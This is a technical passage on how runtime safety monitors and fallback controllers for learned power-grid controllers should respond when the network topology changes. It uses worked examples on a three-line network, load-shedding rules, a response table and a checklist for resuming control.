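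The old controller is the weak point. In one simulated example, the mass of a space-station structure rose by 20%. The system updated its model 11 seconds later, and performance recovered within about 25 seconds of the change. On the three-line network, a transfer climbing by 2 MW a second would rise by 22 MW before the update and by about 50 MW before the recovery. The delay might be longer, because the paper elsewhere gives six minutes for one adaptation cycle on this system. In six minutes the transfer would rise by 720 MW, more than twice what all three lines can carry.

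For linear models, Li and colleagues prove that repeated updates keep the system stable if they are far enough apart. At each switch, an energy-like measure may jump by a factor of up to μ, and the new controller then shrinks it by a factor of at least λ per step. The number of steps between switches must exceed

ln μ / ln(1/λ)

For the space-station structure, μ is 3.2 and λ is 0.96, which gives 29 steps. This shows that the system eventually settles, but it may cross a safety limit first. The proof also assumes that each controller suits the system it runs on, which may be false between the change and the update.

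If the system becomes unstable, AURORA returns to the last stable controller. This helps when a bad update caused the instability, but it may not help when the plant has changed, because the earlier controller was designed for the old plant. A grid monitor using this approach would need another safeguard until a new controller is ready, and it would have to recompute its recoverable set as well as its model. The paper's tests do not include a grid.

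### Protection that needs little of the model

A relay that opens a line when the current is too high doesn't use the topology, so it protects the line even when every network model is wrong. But opening the line may endanger the rest of the grid. Vu and Turitsyn note that most large blackouts begin with short circuits followed by the action of protective equipment.

Suppose two of the three lines are in service, each carrying 125 MW, and their relays act at 120 MW. The first relay to open protects its line but puts all 250 MW on the other. The second relay then opens, and B loses 250 MW of supply. Disconnecting 50 MW of load in B would have brought both lines back to their ratings.

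Load shedding can also work without knowing the topology. A simple rule would disconnect 10 MW in B at a time until no line carries more than 100 MW. It would stop after five steps if two lines carried 125 MW each, and after three steps if three lines carried 110 MW each. The rule works only if power flows from A to B. If it flows the other way, disconnecting load in B makes the overload worse. Load shedding also raises voltage, which is why it may have done harm in Spain.

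Local controllers can act less abruptly than relays. In *Distributed Transient Frequency Control for Power Networks with Stability and Performance Guarantees* (2018), each bus uses only its own state and its neighbours' states, and control effort increases gradually as frequency approaches a limit. Such a controller needs no model of distant parts of the network, but it does need enough reserve power.

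Returning control to operators suits slow problems, such as an overheating line, but would have been too slow in the last minute before the Iberian blackout. Operators may also share the monitor's mistake if their screens use the same state estimator, as the 2003 blackout showed. A handover message should therefore list the readings and breaker positions in doubt, as well as report that the monitor has switched controllers.

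### Robust or adaptive

The main argument for a robust set is that it protects the grid from the first moment of a listed change. It needs no diagnosis, and an auditor can check it in advance. However, it restricts operation even when nothing is wrong, and it may not exist. For example, if B always needs at least 90 MW from A, no operating state satisfies a 70 MW limit.

Adaptive designs, such as libraries and model updates, allow higher transfers in normal operation. They can also respond to conditions that nobody listed, if the new model is good enough. Their guarantee is weakest just after a change, when the monitor may not have identified what happened.

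The choice between an adaptive monitor and a permanent limit depends largely on how long a change can go unnoticed. In the earlier storm example, each line trips independently, about once a year in calm weather and a hundred times as often in a storm. Suppose an adaptive monitor allows 180 MW with all lines in service and lowers the transfer to 100 MW within 30 minutes of a trip. At those trip rates, the chance of a second trip within those 30 minutes is about 0.034% per year. The permanent 100 MW limit costs €7 million a year, so it would pay for itself only if a blackout caused by that second trip cost more than about €20 billion.

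If outages go unnoticed for a day, the annual chance rises to 1.6%, and the permanent limit pays off if a blackout would cost at least about €430 million. In a storm, the stricter limit costs €800 an hour and pays off if a blackout would cost a few million euros. These figures are invented, and real trips are rarely independent. But they favour a robust set for changes that can happen before the monitor responds, and an adaptive design for slower ones. They also support a stricter limit during storms, as suggested earlier, and when breaker reports are unreliable.

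### What to do when the network changes

A monitor's specification should set out the response to each type of change before it happens:

| Change | Learned controller | Limit in force |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | May continue, but may not switch lines | States that are safe in both the old and the new network |
| Confirmed | Fallback takes over | The limit for the new network |
| Suspected | May continue only inside the stricter limit, and may not switch lines | States that are safe in every network that fits the readings |
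| Unlisted | Out of service | Local limits based on direct measurements |

For a planned outage on the three-line network, operators should lower the transfer from 180 to 100 MW before opening the line. The monitor keeps both certificates active until the breaker report and the measured flows both show that the line is out. The same procedure applies when the line returns to service, because adding a line can lower the limit.

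If a trip is confirmed, the monitor immediately calls the fallback and loads the new certificate. It then checks whether the present state is in the new recoverable set. If the transfer is 160 MW, the state is in the set and the fallback can reduce the transfer to the new N-1 limit. A transfer of 180 MW puts the state outside the set, but immediately disconnecting slightly more than 10 MW of load in B would bring the transfer back below 170 MW.

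For a suspected change, the monitor lists the topologies that could explain the readings. If a line may be out, the monitor applies the 100 MW limit and calls the fallback if the transfer exceeds it. The fallback may lower the transfer, which is safe whether or not the line is out, but it should not open a line. The specification needs a deadline for resolving the uncertainty, derived from the time budget for detection. If the uncertainty remains after the deadline, the monitor treats the change as unlisted.

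After an unlisted change, the monitor can still check the fallback's plan at run time if the topology is known and the calculation finishes before the deadline. If no topology fits the readings, the monitor has no model to check the plan with. Automatic line switching should then stop, except for protection, and operators should take over while local rules limit overloads. The same applies when demand is outside the verified range, even if the topology is correct.

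Before the learned controller resumes, the monitor or its operators should repeat these tests:

1. Breaker reports, measured flows and the state estimate agree over several consecutive estimates.
2. Each load, its power factor and its rate of change are within the range the certificate covers.
3. The line ratings, relay settings and contingency list match the present network.
4. The fallback has the reserve that the certificate assumes, and can deliver it in time.
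5. The state is inside the new trigger set with some margin, and each listed outage would leave it in the recoverable set for the resulting network.
6. The monitor meets its deadline with the new model, including in the slowest case.

It also helps to run the learned controller for a while without letting it act and count how often the monitor would have intervened. The safety guarantee does not depend on this test, but a controller that keeps triggering the fallback in the new network has little value there. The safety argument can still hold after engineers retrain the learned controller, but if they have changed the fallback, they need to verify it again and recompute its recoverable sets.
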